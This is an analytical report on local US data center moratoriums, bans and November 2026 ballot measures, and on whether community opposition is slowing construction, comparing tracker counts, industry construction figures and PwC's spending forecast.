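States give cities and counties the power to pause building, usually through the same laws that let them zone land. The city council or county board passes an ordinance that bars its staff from accepting or approving certain applications for a fixed period. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, can't accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center until June 30, 2027.

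A government without zoning power has a weaker legal basis for blocking data centers. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to adopt one and threatened legal action, according to Clean Up City of St. Augustine's *From National Conference of State Legislatures* (2026), a blog repost of an article by that association. Hill County, Texas, adopted a ban, but it ended early after a developer sued.

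Most moratoriums seem to last between six months and a year. The town of Lysander, New York, adopted a six-month moratorium in May 2026, at a meeting where more than 350 residents turned out against a 300-megawatt campus, the Rockefeller Institute reports. In Memphis, where xAI's gas turbines had already caused a long fight, the city council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium. It then voted 7–5 on October 20 for a 135-day pause, which will expire in early March.

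State law sometimes limits how long a pause can last. In Washington State, a city can pause applications for six months, or for a year if it adopts a work plan for its studies. It can then renew the pause six months at a time after a public hearing.

Officials also have a constitutional reason to keep a first pause short, because landowners can argue that a long one amounts to taking their property without payment. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but it suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Two six-month pauses in a row are easier to defend than a single two-year pause.

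A moratorium usually leaves buildings under construction alone. It may not apply to earlier applications either, depending on the state's rules on vested rights, which were the main issue between DC Blox and the Nashville Zoo. Other developers don't need the frozen permit until after the pause ends. SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that only three, with 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in areas with local moratoriums, were likely to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. (That estimate leaves out the state's own pause in Texas.)

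During the pause, planning staff study the likely effects and draft zoning rules, the planning commission holds hearings on them, and the council votes. The draft ordinance in Memphis, for example, covers backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment, wastewater, traffic, vibration, noise and air quality. Four months may not be enough for all this. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, and on November 9 its council spent more than three hours on the proposed rules before sending part of them back to the planning commission.

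When a moratorium expires, the old zoning applies again unless the council has replaced it. That zoning may not mention data centers, which leaves a zoning official to decide whether one is a warehouse or an office, as in Nashville. A council that needs more time to write new rules can extend the moratorium. Edmond's council voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium six days after the midterm elections.

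A few governments go on to ban data centers permanently. In August 2026, the National League of Cities listed three such bans, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). They were in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri, which had begun with a one-year pause in 2025.

### How many places have acted?

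The best recent figure is nearly 500, because it counts communities and excludes milder rules. Other totals from 2026 range from 54 to more than 530, partly because moratoriums spread so fast and partly because trackers count different things.

Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, from mid-August, cites the highest total, Heatmap's count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. Fewer than 530 places may have paused or banned data centers, because one county can pass several laws and a noise or setback rule might count as a restriction.

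The lowest totals are mostly older or less complete. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a Good Jobs First count of more than 54 local moratoriums in May. In August, the National League of Cities knew of only 76 local governments that had attempted a pause or ban. A dashboard run by the newsletter Interconnected showed 183 active moratoriums that month, up from 55 in April. But Bommarito's data show 173 new ones in June alone, so both August counts must have left out many moratoriums. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, gives a more plausible midyear total of over 300 since 2023. The vast majority date from 2026, and the bans are concentrated in the Midwest and South.

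In June, there were about 40 new moratoriums or bans a week. Going from a total of about 300 at the end of June to nearly 500 in early October would take around 14 a week, and Urbano's *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing* (2026) found eight in the week of September 14. These numbers come from different trackers, but they suggest that new moratoriums and bans peaked around June and then continued at a slower pace.

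Some of the early pauses among the nearly 500 have expired. Only a little over 1 percent of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States have acted, and they aren't necessarily where developers want to build. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, even though new facilities are increasingly planned for rural ones.

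### Rules adopted before a project arrives

A growing number of local governments act before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch called this a new phase in its September briefing and listed several cases:

| Place | Date (2026) | Length | Reason for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One year | Google's $2 billion proposal in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18 months | Time to write land-use and environmental rules |
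| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six months | Developers had approached nearby towns |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Through 2031 | Limited local water supply |

Superior and Harpersville were both reacting to their neighbors. If Hermantown approves Google's campus, Superior could get some of the construction traffic but none of the property tax. If it refuses, the developer may look nearby. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reports that developers have sometimes responded to a moratorium by turning to adjacent places. A moratorium in one town therefore gives the next town a reason to adopt its own, which may be part of why moratoriums spread so quickly.

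Independence County's pause is unusually long. It will last more than four years, compared with 32 months in the Supreme Court case. The county may still be fairly safe from a lawsuit for now, because no developer has a rejected application or money at stake there. A landowner with an offer from a data center company would have a better case.

In September, Woodford County, a horse-farming area next to Lexington, adopted what Urbano calls Kentucky's first permanent data center ban. The ban has no end date, but a later county government could repeal it. Permanent bans carry more legal risk in states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, where courts may strike down zoning that entirely excludes a legitimate land use. Related Digital made that argument against Saline Township.

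Some governments have taken less drastic steps. Prince William County, Virginia, where the PW Digital Gateway failed, moved in September to end by-right development of data centers, which would give its elected board a vote on every new proposal. The city council of Jefferson, Texas, unanimously passed a resolution against data centers, but it doesn't bind developers.

Large cities are more likely to have applications pending when they act. Seattle's one-year pause affected several proposed projects, according to Techstrong IT. Cleveland's council approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centers, which presumably excludes server rooms inside hospitals and offices. Boise, Idaho, was an exception, with no applications for a "mega data center" when its mayor proposed a moratorium on them on November 6. The council approved it four days later with immediate effect, which gave developers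 little time to file under the old rules.

Acting early has some advantages for residents. Officials can set noise limits and ask for water data before a developer hires local lawyers or asks anyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the rules apply to every applicant. But officials have to write those rules without knowing what a particular developer would offer, so they may turn away a project that residents would have accepted.

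Brookings, a policy research organization, argues that pauses won't reduce the demand for computing power and that communities need better oversight of the data centers that get built. A pause is compatible with better oversight if officials use it to write the rules. It is harder to defend if they let it expire or keep renewing it without writing any.

### What early bans do to the count of stalled projects

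Early bans like Woodford County's leave no project for Data Center Watch to count, so a falling total could be misleading. Suppose developers propose one data center in each of 100 counties. Opponents stall 90 percent of the projects in 40 hostile counties, or 36, and 10 percent in the other 60, or six. The count is 42 stalled projects, and the other 58 go ahead.

Now suppose that 30 of the hostile counties ban data centers in advance. If developers drop those 30 projects, the count of stalled projects falls to 15, and 55 go ahead. If they move all 30 to friendlier counties, the count falls to 18, and 82 go ahead. Either way, the count drops by more than half and opponents appear to win less often, even though far more land is off limits. The count also doesn't show whether developers end up building slightly fewer projects than before or many more.

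Moratoriums have probably prevented few disputes so far. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, found that four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centers and no plans beyond an early stage. Bans in places that developers weren't considering can't have prevented many disputes. They could matter more as developers search farther from existing hubs, and a list of counties with bans would then be useful alongside the count of stalled projects.

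### Port Washington and Monterey Park

The first widely reported vote against data centers took place on April 7, 2026, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city north of Milwaukee. The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A local group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, had put it on the ballot by collecting signatures.

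The measure requires voter approval before the city creates a tax incremental district with a projected base value of $10 million or more, or project costs above $10 million. In such a district, a city pays for the roads and pipes a development needs and recovers the money from the increase in property tax on the site. Voters can therefore refuse the subsidy, but a developer willing to pay for its own roads and pipes could still build a data center.

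The measure also did not stop the campus that prompted it, a 1.3-gigawatt project for Oracle and OpenAI that was already under construction. Business groups then challenged the measure in court, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026).

Voters in Monterey Park, a Los Angeles suburb, went much further and banned data centers everywhere in the city. Measure NDC, which wrote the ban into the city's general plan, passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88 percent, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The ban stays in force unless voters reverse it, so winning over the council isn't enough for a developer to build. The measure followed months of conflict over a proposed data center on Saturn Avenue.

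### The votes of November 3

Data Center Watch, linking to Ballotpedia, wrote in late September that 17 measures had advanced in the 2026 election cycle. A month later, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) reported 41 for November alone. The trackers were probably catching up with measures that had already qualified, rather than recording a movement that more than doubled in four weeks, because local deadlines for a November ballot mostly fall in the summer.

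Voters favored limits in 40 of the 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*:

| Type of measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning for unincorporated areas | 2 | Adams County, Ohio | Approved |
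| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning for a data center | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio | Defeated |
| Other step toward a data center | 2 | Boulder City, Nevada; Ashville, Ohio | Defeated |
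| Review of large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota | Defeated |

Harwood was the exception. The measure there would have required a review of certain industrial developments, not only data centers, so some voters may have rejected it for unrelated reasons.

How much each result matters depends on the wording of the measure. Grove City's Issue 28 requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or need more than half a million gallons of water a day. Almost any large data center would meet that test. Janesville's rule applies only to projects costing more than $450 million on one former factory site. The four votes in Wilmington concerned four parcels for the same proposed $6 billion data center.

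Nine of the 40 votes for limits were non-binding, and several others only add a step before approval. Mahoney (2026) therefore overstated the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Ohio accounted for 21 of the 41 measures, so the results cover much less of the country than the total suggests.

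Even so, Mahoney reports that 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, slightly more than the 75 percent opposed in the highest of the national polls. The places that voted aren't typical, since citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably where they expected to win. But these voters had probably heard more about data centers than most poll respondents, including the case for jobs and tax revenue, and most still voted for limits.

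Many petitions never reached a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on a data center's tax incentives. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. In Ohio, a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by July 1. It doesn't seem to have qualified, since none of the November tallies includes a statewide measure.

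Two more measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, were due for a vote in December. The Clarksville measures concern bonds for data centers, and the Mandan measure would prohibit data centers.

### Did data centers decide any candidate's race?

The data center issue probably decided some local races, but there is no good evidence that it decided a state or federal one. Before the midterms, Data Center Watch saw "limited evidence" that the issue consistently determines who wins.

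The clearest case is still Festus, Missouri. Every council incumbent on the April ballot lost, and Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* attributes their defeat largely to the data center they had approved. Local elections also changed the course of earlier disputes in Cascade Locks, Oregon, and King George, Virginia. In races like these, turnout is low, candidates are often not divided by party, and voters know how each incumbent voted on the project.

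Races for higher office involve many more issues. After Democrats did well in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in November 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. In the 2026 midterms, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, and Republicans hadn't increased their numbers in any chamber. A swing that broad must have had causes besides data centers, and the totals don't show how much data centers added to it.

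Voters angry about data centers also have little reason to choose one candidate for governor over the other on this issue when both promise restrictions. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) compared the 20 nominees in ten states that expect a lot of new data center capacity in 2028. Nine wanted a pause on new construction and the other 11 wanted conditions on it, with a roughly even split by party. In Ohio and Oregon, both nominees supported a pause.

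Ballot measures also let people vote against data centers without voting against their party. Port Washington, in Ozaukee County, which has backed Republicans for more than 20 years, passed its measure by about two to one in a year when a Republican president was promoting the local campus. A better test of how the issue affects candidates would compare council members who approved a disputed project with colleagues in the same town who opposed it. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the 2026 elections.

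## Is local opposition slowing construction overall?

Local opposition doesn't yet seem to have slowed data center construction nationally. It has probably affected where companies build, and it could reduce how much capacity opens from about 2028, because a project that a county refuses today would usually have taken at least two years to finish.

### Record construction

The property firm CBRE tracks eight primary markets, including Northern Virginia, Atlanta and Dallas. At the end of 2025, CBRE reported the first fall in capacity under construction since 2020. It blamed permitting, zoning and trouble getting power, and didn't expect a new high in 2026. Six months later, CBRE (2026) reported a record:

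| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | 6.35 GW | 5.99 GW | 7.48 GW |
| Completed | 6.94 GW | 9.43 GW | 10.90 GW |
| Vacancy | – | 1.4% | 1.4% |

(The completed capacity for 2024 is a calculation from CBRE's growth rate.)

The amount under construction can reach a record even if companies aren't starting more buildings, because the total also rises when each building takes longer. If companies start 10 gigawatts a year and construction takes 18 months, 15 gigawatts are under way at any time. If construction slows to 24 months, the total rises to 20 gigawatts even though companies start no more than before. This could be happening now, since CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) reports that power constraints are extending completion times.

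Adding the change in completed capacity to the change in capacity under construction, both from the table, gives a rough estimate of how much capacity companies started building. By that measure, they started about 2.1 gigawatts in all of 2025 and 3.0 gigawatts in the first half of 2026. So the record reflects a large increase in new construction, not just projects taking longer to build.

However, CBRE's figures mostly cover space for lease. They typically exclude companies' own campuses, as Hansen (2026) notes in *Georgia has no peers for data center construction*. They also miss the rural counties outside the eight markets, where many of the disputes are. The property firm JLL counts 66 gigawatts under construction in North America, including 28 in buildings that companies will occupy themselves, according to Steele (2026) in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*. Owner-occupied buildings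 alone can't explain the gap between CBRE's 7.48 gigawatts and JLL's 66. JLL also covers more places, and it may count a whole campus once work begins on the first building.

Construction spending has also risen, to an annual pace of more than $75 billion, up nearly 60 percent from a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures (Phillips, 2026, *Data center construction spending surged in July*). That covers only the buildings, which make up roughly 20 percent of a data center's full cost. ConstructConnect, a construction data company, counted $84.1 billion of project starts in the first part of 2026 (Laezman, 2026, *Data Center Spending Surges*). In September, the trade publication Construction Dive still described a "boom" (Obando and Han, 2026, *Analyzing the US data center construction boom*). In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*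 said delays and moratoriums were real but "not the whole story".

Scheduled starts are a less certain measure than actual starts. In July, Industrial Info Resources was tracking $204 billion of US data center construction due to begin in the third quarter. Only 42 projects, worth $74 billion, were highly likely to start on time, according to Levin (2026), in *U.S. Q3 Data Center Kickoffs Drive Billions in Project Spending*.

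The $74 billion is close to the $68 billion of projects that Data Center Watch counted as stalled in the previous quarter. But the comparison makes opposition look larger than it is, because the $68 billion includes projects that are only delayed and others that wouldn't have broken ground that quarter anyway.

### How many projects are late?

The most widely quoted estimate of delays comes from Sightline Climate, a research firm that predicted in February 2026 that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due that year would open late. According to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), the firm tracked 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, totaling 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Only 5 of those 16 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no visible progress, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.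 The predicted range is a judgment based largely on one earlier year, 2025, when 26 percent of the expected capacity was delayed. Wang concluded that 30 to 50 percent "wouldn't be surprising" for 2026.

It also fits poorly with Sightline's own data. If only the 5 gigawatts under construction opened, 69 percent of the capacity would be late. For only 30 to 50 percent to be late, developers would have to finish another 3 to 6 gigawatts that had shown no sign of construction in February. Sightline may have expected some developers to build very quickly, or suspected that it had missed some construction sites.

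SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing forecast, argues that Sightline missed a lot. Sightline's data showed about 12 gigawatts due in the United States in 2026, of which 5 were under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used satellite images and found that the two largest technology companies alone had more than that under construction, not counting anything by outside developers. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by about 1 percent for company-owned buildings in North America and by less than 5 percent for leased ones.

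SynMax, another satellite-based forecaster, expects 14 to 16 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2026, compared with the 21 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis and Industrial Info Resources forecast. That would be a shortfall of 24 to 33 percent, close to the bottom of Sightline's range. But 14 to 16 gigawatts is nearly all the capacity Sightline expected to be scheduled worldwide, so Sightline probably undercounted construction badly, even if its percentage turns out to be about right.

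Sightline Climate (2026) gave its estimate for global capacity and did not say that half of US data centers would be canceled, contrary to some headlines. Axios reported that the firm expected record openings in 2026 despite the delays. Sightline had found only nine canceled projects, while Heatmap found at least 25 canceled over local opposition in the United States in 2025 alone, so Sightline's list evidently misses many of the projects that residents stop.

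In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) presented Sightline's February outlook as a recent report from Currence, the name Sightline had adopted in June, as its founders explain in Zou and Taylor's *The IPO boom is back, baby!*. The article repeated the February figures of 777 projects, 5 gigawatts under construction and 30 to 50 percent. Those figures are unlikely to have stayed identical through five months of construction, so the July coverage doesn't show whether delays had become more or less common since February.

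### Power, equipment or opposition?

Sightline lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as causes of delay but doesn't say how much each contributes, so its estimate doesn't show how many gigawatts opposition delayed.

Other evidence suggests that power and equipment problems delay construction more than local opposition does. Gordon Dolven, CBRE's director of data center research, said that "power and electrical equipment is still the main driver of construction delays", according to CIO Dive (2026). Needing a new transmission line or power plant can add years to a project. David Pickering of Industrial Info Resources said in May that delays were typically due to supply-chain bottlenecks. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that some bushings, a component of large transformers, take three to five years to arrive.

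But opposition matters more before construction begins, which is when residents mostly stop projects. A late transformer, by contrast, delays a building that already has its permits. Olivia Wang, who wrote Sightline's outlook, told Latitude Media (2026) that community resistance was "now a true material driver of attrition", meaning projects that drop out altogether. Opposition can therefore be a minor reason for late openings in 2026 and a major reason other projects never start.

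CBRE has expressed both views. Mike Lash, a CBRE executive, told Hansen that "our only limitation is the power", but in its report for the same period, CBRE calls local opposition "a serious obstacle" and ranks community engagement alongside power as a constraint on development. Lash was talking about Atlanta, where construction is booming, and may also have been thinking of projects that already had approval.

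The causes of a delay are sometimes impossible to separate. The developer of Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, planned to generate the project's own electricity from two gas plants. It asked for permits to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each plant, because a higher level would bring much stricter federal requirements. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and extended their review by three months.

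In April 2026, Oracle, the future occupant, withdrew the proposal for gas plants and applied for fuel cells, which would emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and New Mexico's State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Environmental groups had intervened, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still forecasting the first half of 2027.

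Opponents contributed to Project Jupiter's delay, but mostly by objecting to its power supply. With a ready grid connection, the campus would have needed neither the gas plants nor the pipeline. A tracker that assigns one cause to each delay could reasonably list this one under either opposition or power.

### What becomes of stalled projects?

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows a full set of stalled projects to see how many are later built, redesigned, moved or abandoned. The closest figures come from Industrial Info Resources. Among US projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, it found 286 canceled, worth about $152 billion, and 67 on hold, worth about $53 billion. These figures cover every cause, not only opposition. They also can't show what share of stalled projects resume, because a project that resumes presumably leaves the list.

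The known outcomes vary. QTS and Compass Datacenters both abandoned the PW Digital Gateway in Virginia. It was one of ten delayed projects in Data Center Watch's first report but accounted for 53 percent of their value, so more than half of that value has gone from delayed to blocked. Tract moved to a nearby site in Arizona, and DC Blox returned to Henrico County with a smaller building. Related Digital settled its lawsuit against Saline Township, Michigan. According to CBRE, it has since arranged $16 billion of construction financing with the investment firm Blackstone.

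Some projects listed as delayed have probably already been abandoned. Developers have little reason to announce that they have given up on a project, and Wang says in *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar 2026) that a delay is often the clearest public sign that they have. Counting every delay as temporary would therefore understate how many projects opposition stops.

Project Blue, a campus southeast of Tucson, Arizona, shows how a project can go ahead after a refusal by changing its plans instead of its site. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex about 290 acres of county land so that the campus could use city water. After crowded public meetings, Tucson's council voted unanimously against the annexation in August 2025. But the site was outside the city, and Pima County's board had already approved the rezoning that June.

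Beale switched from water cooling to closed-loop air cooling, which needs far less water. The company could then build on the same land without the city's consent.

Opponents kept up the pressure after construction began on Project Blue. In July 2026, a recycling and green waste business stopped supplying water to the construction crews because of public backlash (Cree, 2026, *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*). The contractor presumably had to find another supplier, but the project continued. By December, the developer was aiming to finish in 2028, and more data center proposals had appeared across Southern Arizona (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

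The council's vote saved water, which had been a central complaint. But people near the site will still live by a large data center, and Tucson gave up the chance to set conditions through an annexation agreement. A count of refusals would record the case as a win for opponents, even though the developer still gets its building.

### Moved or lost?

Total construction should stay roughly steady if opposition mainly pushes projects to places with less resistance. If opposition mainly prevents capacity from being built or makes it more expensive, construction starts should eventually fall, and rents should rise most where approvals are hardest to get.

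The national totals fit the first account better. Construction starts rose in the first half of 2026, after a year of growing opposition, and new building is shifting to different places. Capacity under construction grew 16.5 percent in Northern Virginia, which CBRE says was slower than the previous year because of land and permitting constraints. It grew 52.3 percent in Atlanta, which overtook Northern Virginia for the first time. JLL finds that 77 percent of capacity under construction is now in what it calls frontier markets, such as West Texas, Ohio, Louisiana and the Carolinas. Texas has the most planned construction but only 14 of the 353 canceled or paused projects on Industrial Info Resources' list.

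Knuhtsen and colleagues write that experienced developers control land in several places at once. When a council looks likely to refuse, they withdraw before the vote and move to a friendlier jurisdiction, submit a different design, or choose an old industrial site that needs fewer approvals. They lose the first site but still house the customer's computers elsewhere.

Companies have other reasons to move, though. Northern Virginia is short of land and power, and West Texas has plenty of both, so construction would have spread out even without protests. Developers also build in places where people object. Atlanta leads the country in construction, and Georgia is among the states with the most canceled and paused projects, because opposition tends to grow where companies build the most.

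Rents don't settle the question. They rose 6.7 percent in six months for tenants needing at least 10 megawatts, which a shortage caused by opposition could explain, but so could strong demand. Rents also rose 14.5 percent in fast-growing Atlanta and only 1.5 percent in Northern Virginia, the reverse of what we would expect under the second account. CBRE attributes the small increases in the tightest markets to a lack of deals, so rents there may not reflect how scarce space is. Vacancy doesn't settle the question either, because strong demand keeps it low whether or not opposition is slowing construction.

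Opposition may also have reduced construction even though the total was a record. If it had removed 5 percent of the capacity that companies would otherwise have been building, CBRE's total without opposition would have been about 7.9 gigawatts instead of 7.48, and either total would have been a record.

The two accounts overlap because a project that moves usually opens later. If a 300-megawatt campus opens elsewhere two years late, 600 megawatt-years of capacity are lost, compared with 9,000 over 30 years if nobody replaces it. Moving the campus therefore avoids 93 percent of the loss, but the two-year delay may matter a great deal to an AI company trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

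Opposition can also raise a project's costs without making it relocate. Virginia's new tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, would cost a campus running at 100 megawatts around the clock about $9.6 million a year. At $10 million per megawatt, the campus would cost around $1 billion to build, so the annual tax would equal about 1 percent of the construction cost. This is unlikely to stop a company that badly needs the capacity, but it could affect a choice between two otherwise similar states. CBRE says it is too early to judge the tax's effect.

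Displacement is the better explanation for projects that had a committed customer and financing, since that customer still needs the capacity. Many canceled projects had neither. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition often kills a speculative rezoning but rarely stops a well-funded project that is already under way. If they are right, the country loses less than the total value of canceled projects, but it also gains less from relocation, because the speculative projects had no customer to relocate. Researchers could test for displacement directly by finding the intended customer of each refused project and recording where and when it got its capacity instead. Customers' names are often secret, which is probably one reason nobody has published such a test.

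### Why a shortfall could still come

Most projects under construction in June 2026 won local approval in 2025 or earlier, before disputes surged at the start of 2026. A data center can take more than four years to go from land purchase to opening, according to SemiAnalysis. Construction figures are therefore a poor measure of what councils are refusing now.

A drop in approvals takes months to affect construction. Suppose local governments approve 10 gigawatts of data centers a year, developers break ground six months after each approval, and construction takes 18 months. If approvals fell by 30 percent in April 2026, groundbreakings would fall in October 2026, and the amount under construction would then decline gradually from 15 gigawatts to 10.5. Openings wouldn't fall until April 2028. A survey in June 2026 would still show 15 gigawatts under construction, despite the drop in approvals.

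Steele reports that most tenants securing space now are contracting for delivery in 2028. Because 95 percent of the capacity under construction is already committed, a company that loses a site to a local vote can't easily rent a replacement that will open soon.

Developers added 25 gigawatts to their project pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to figures from the energy analytics firm Wood Mackenzie in Munis (2026). The drop may have been an early sign of a slowdown, but it came before the surge in opposition in the first quarter of 2026, so it can't be an effect of that surge. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Hertz-Shargel attributed it to crowded grid queues, which led developers to concentrate on existing projects. The US pipeline still more than doubled during the year, to 241 gigawatts, and only a third of that was under active development, so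 developers could add far fewer proposals and still have more than they can build.

After the midterm elections, investors began to worry about a later shortfall. On November 5, 2026, an index of semiconductor stocks fell as much as 11.2 percent, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12 percent. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports fears that the Democrats' victory would slow construction. The bank UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the US capacity expected to open in 2028.

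The sell-off is weak evidence that opposition will have that effect. Stocks had rallied the day after the election, when investors already knew most of the results (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). Investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. The sell-off came two days after voters rejected data centers in local ballots (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*), but most of those votes each affected a single town.

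UBS's estimate depends on pauses that new governors hadn't yet ordered. Its choice of 2028 still makes sense, because a pause like New York's delays new permits but leaves most current construction alone. If such pauses spread and developers can't find enough sites elsewhere, groundbreakings should fall in 2027, well before openings do.

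## How do the stalled sums compare with a $32 trillion forecast?

The $68 billion is about 0.2 percent of the $32 trillion that the consulting firm PwC expects the world to spend on data centers by 2050. This ratio is a poor guide to the significance of opposition because it compares three months of disputes in one country with 25 years of spending worldwide. Other ratios from the same sources are about 1 percent and 70 percent, but none of these ratios measures how much investment opponents prevent.

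Uko's headline paired the two figures in September and added that investment was reportedly "still on track" to reach $32 trillion. The forecast can't show that investment has withstood the opposition, because PwC published it on September 2, almost three weeks before the second-quarter count came out, and none of its scenarios tests the effect of local opposition.

### What PwC forecast

PwC commissioned the forecast from Oxford Economics. It covers capital spending on data center buildings and the equipment inside them in 46 countries and territories from 2026 through 2050, in 2025 dollars, so inflation doesn't add to the sums. In the central scenario, annual spending rises from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050. The total is $31.6 trillion, which press reports round to $32 trillion. The United States accounts for $15.1 trillion of it, or 48 percent.

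PwC also published four alternatives, without saying how likely each one is:

| Scenario | World total, 2026–2050 | Difference from central scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Central | $31.6 trillion | – |
| Faster AI adoption | Nearly $50 trillion | Nearly 60% higher |
| Slower AI adoption | About $22 trillion | About 30% lower |
| Trade war disrupts chip supply | $25.5 trillion | 19% lower |
| Countries keep critical computing at home | $29.5 trillion | 7% lower |

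Oxford Economics built the central scenario in three steps. First, it estimated world demand for computing, in megawatts of computing equipment, from economic growth and an adoption curve on which use rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Next, it divided the megawatts among countries using a statistical model with 11 variables and an analysis of projects in the pipeline up to 2030. Finally, it applied construction and equipment costs to each country's capacity.

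Most of the money goes to equipment, which the forecast assumes companies will replace every four to six years. From 2026 to 2050, annual equipment spending triples from $560 billion to almost $1.7 trillion, while construction spending falls from about $240 billion to about $126 billion. Equipment's share of the total rises from 70 percent to 93 percent. According to PwC, each dollar of construction commits the market to about $12 of later equipment spending.

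PwC has an interest in publishing a huge number, because huge numbers attract clients. It advises investors, companies and governments, and its report ends with recommendations for all three. Per year, its forecast is a little over twice the cost of building the internet, which PwC puts at $3.29 trillion for the six years from 1996 to 2001. PwC calls its forecast "orders of magnitude larger", but it is comparing totals for periods of different lengths.

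### Three ratios from the same figures

| Stalled projects | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion, April–June 2026 | World spending, 2026–2050 ($31.6 trillion) | 0.2% |
| $198 billion, January–June 2026 | US spending, 2026–2050 ($15.1 trillion) | 1.3% |
| $68 billion, April–June 2026 | US spending in one quarter of 2026 (about $96 billion) | 71% |

The $198 billion is the sum of the $130 billion that Data Center Watch counted in the first quarter and the $68 billion it counted in the second, and may include some projects twice. The $96 billion in quarterly US spending is an estimate, because PwC's report gives no US figure for 2026 alone. It assumes that the US share of this year's $800 billion is 48 percent, the same as its share of the long-run total. If the true share is 60 percent, US spending is $120 billion a quarter and the last ratio drops to 57 percent.

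The first two ratios are low mainly because they compare a few months of disputes with a quarter century of spending. If opponents stalled $68 billion every quarter through 2050, the total would reach $6.8 trillion, or 45 percent of the US forecast. This calculation only illustrates how much the length of the period affects the result and is not a prediction.

The third ratio compares one quarter with one quarter, but it overstates the effect of opposition instead of understating it, because developers would have spent the $68 billion over many years. The same calculation for the first quarter gives 136 percent. Opponents can't have stopped more than all US spending, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of spending they stopped.

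### What a fairer comparison would need

PwC counts the chips and servers inside each data center, but some of Data Center Watch's values apparently exclude them, including the $10 million per megawatt listed for the two Virginia projects. Bank of America puts the full cost at $49 million to $57 million per megawatt, according to ServerNews' *Мировые затраты на строительство ЦОД уже в этом году достигнут $1 трлн* (2026), a Russian trade report. The Virginia values are therefore about a fifth of what PwC would count for the same campuses, before adding any replacement equipment.

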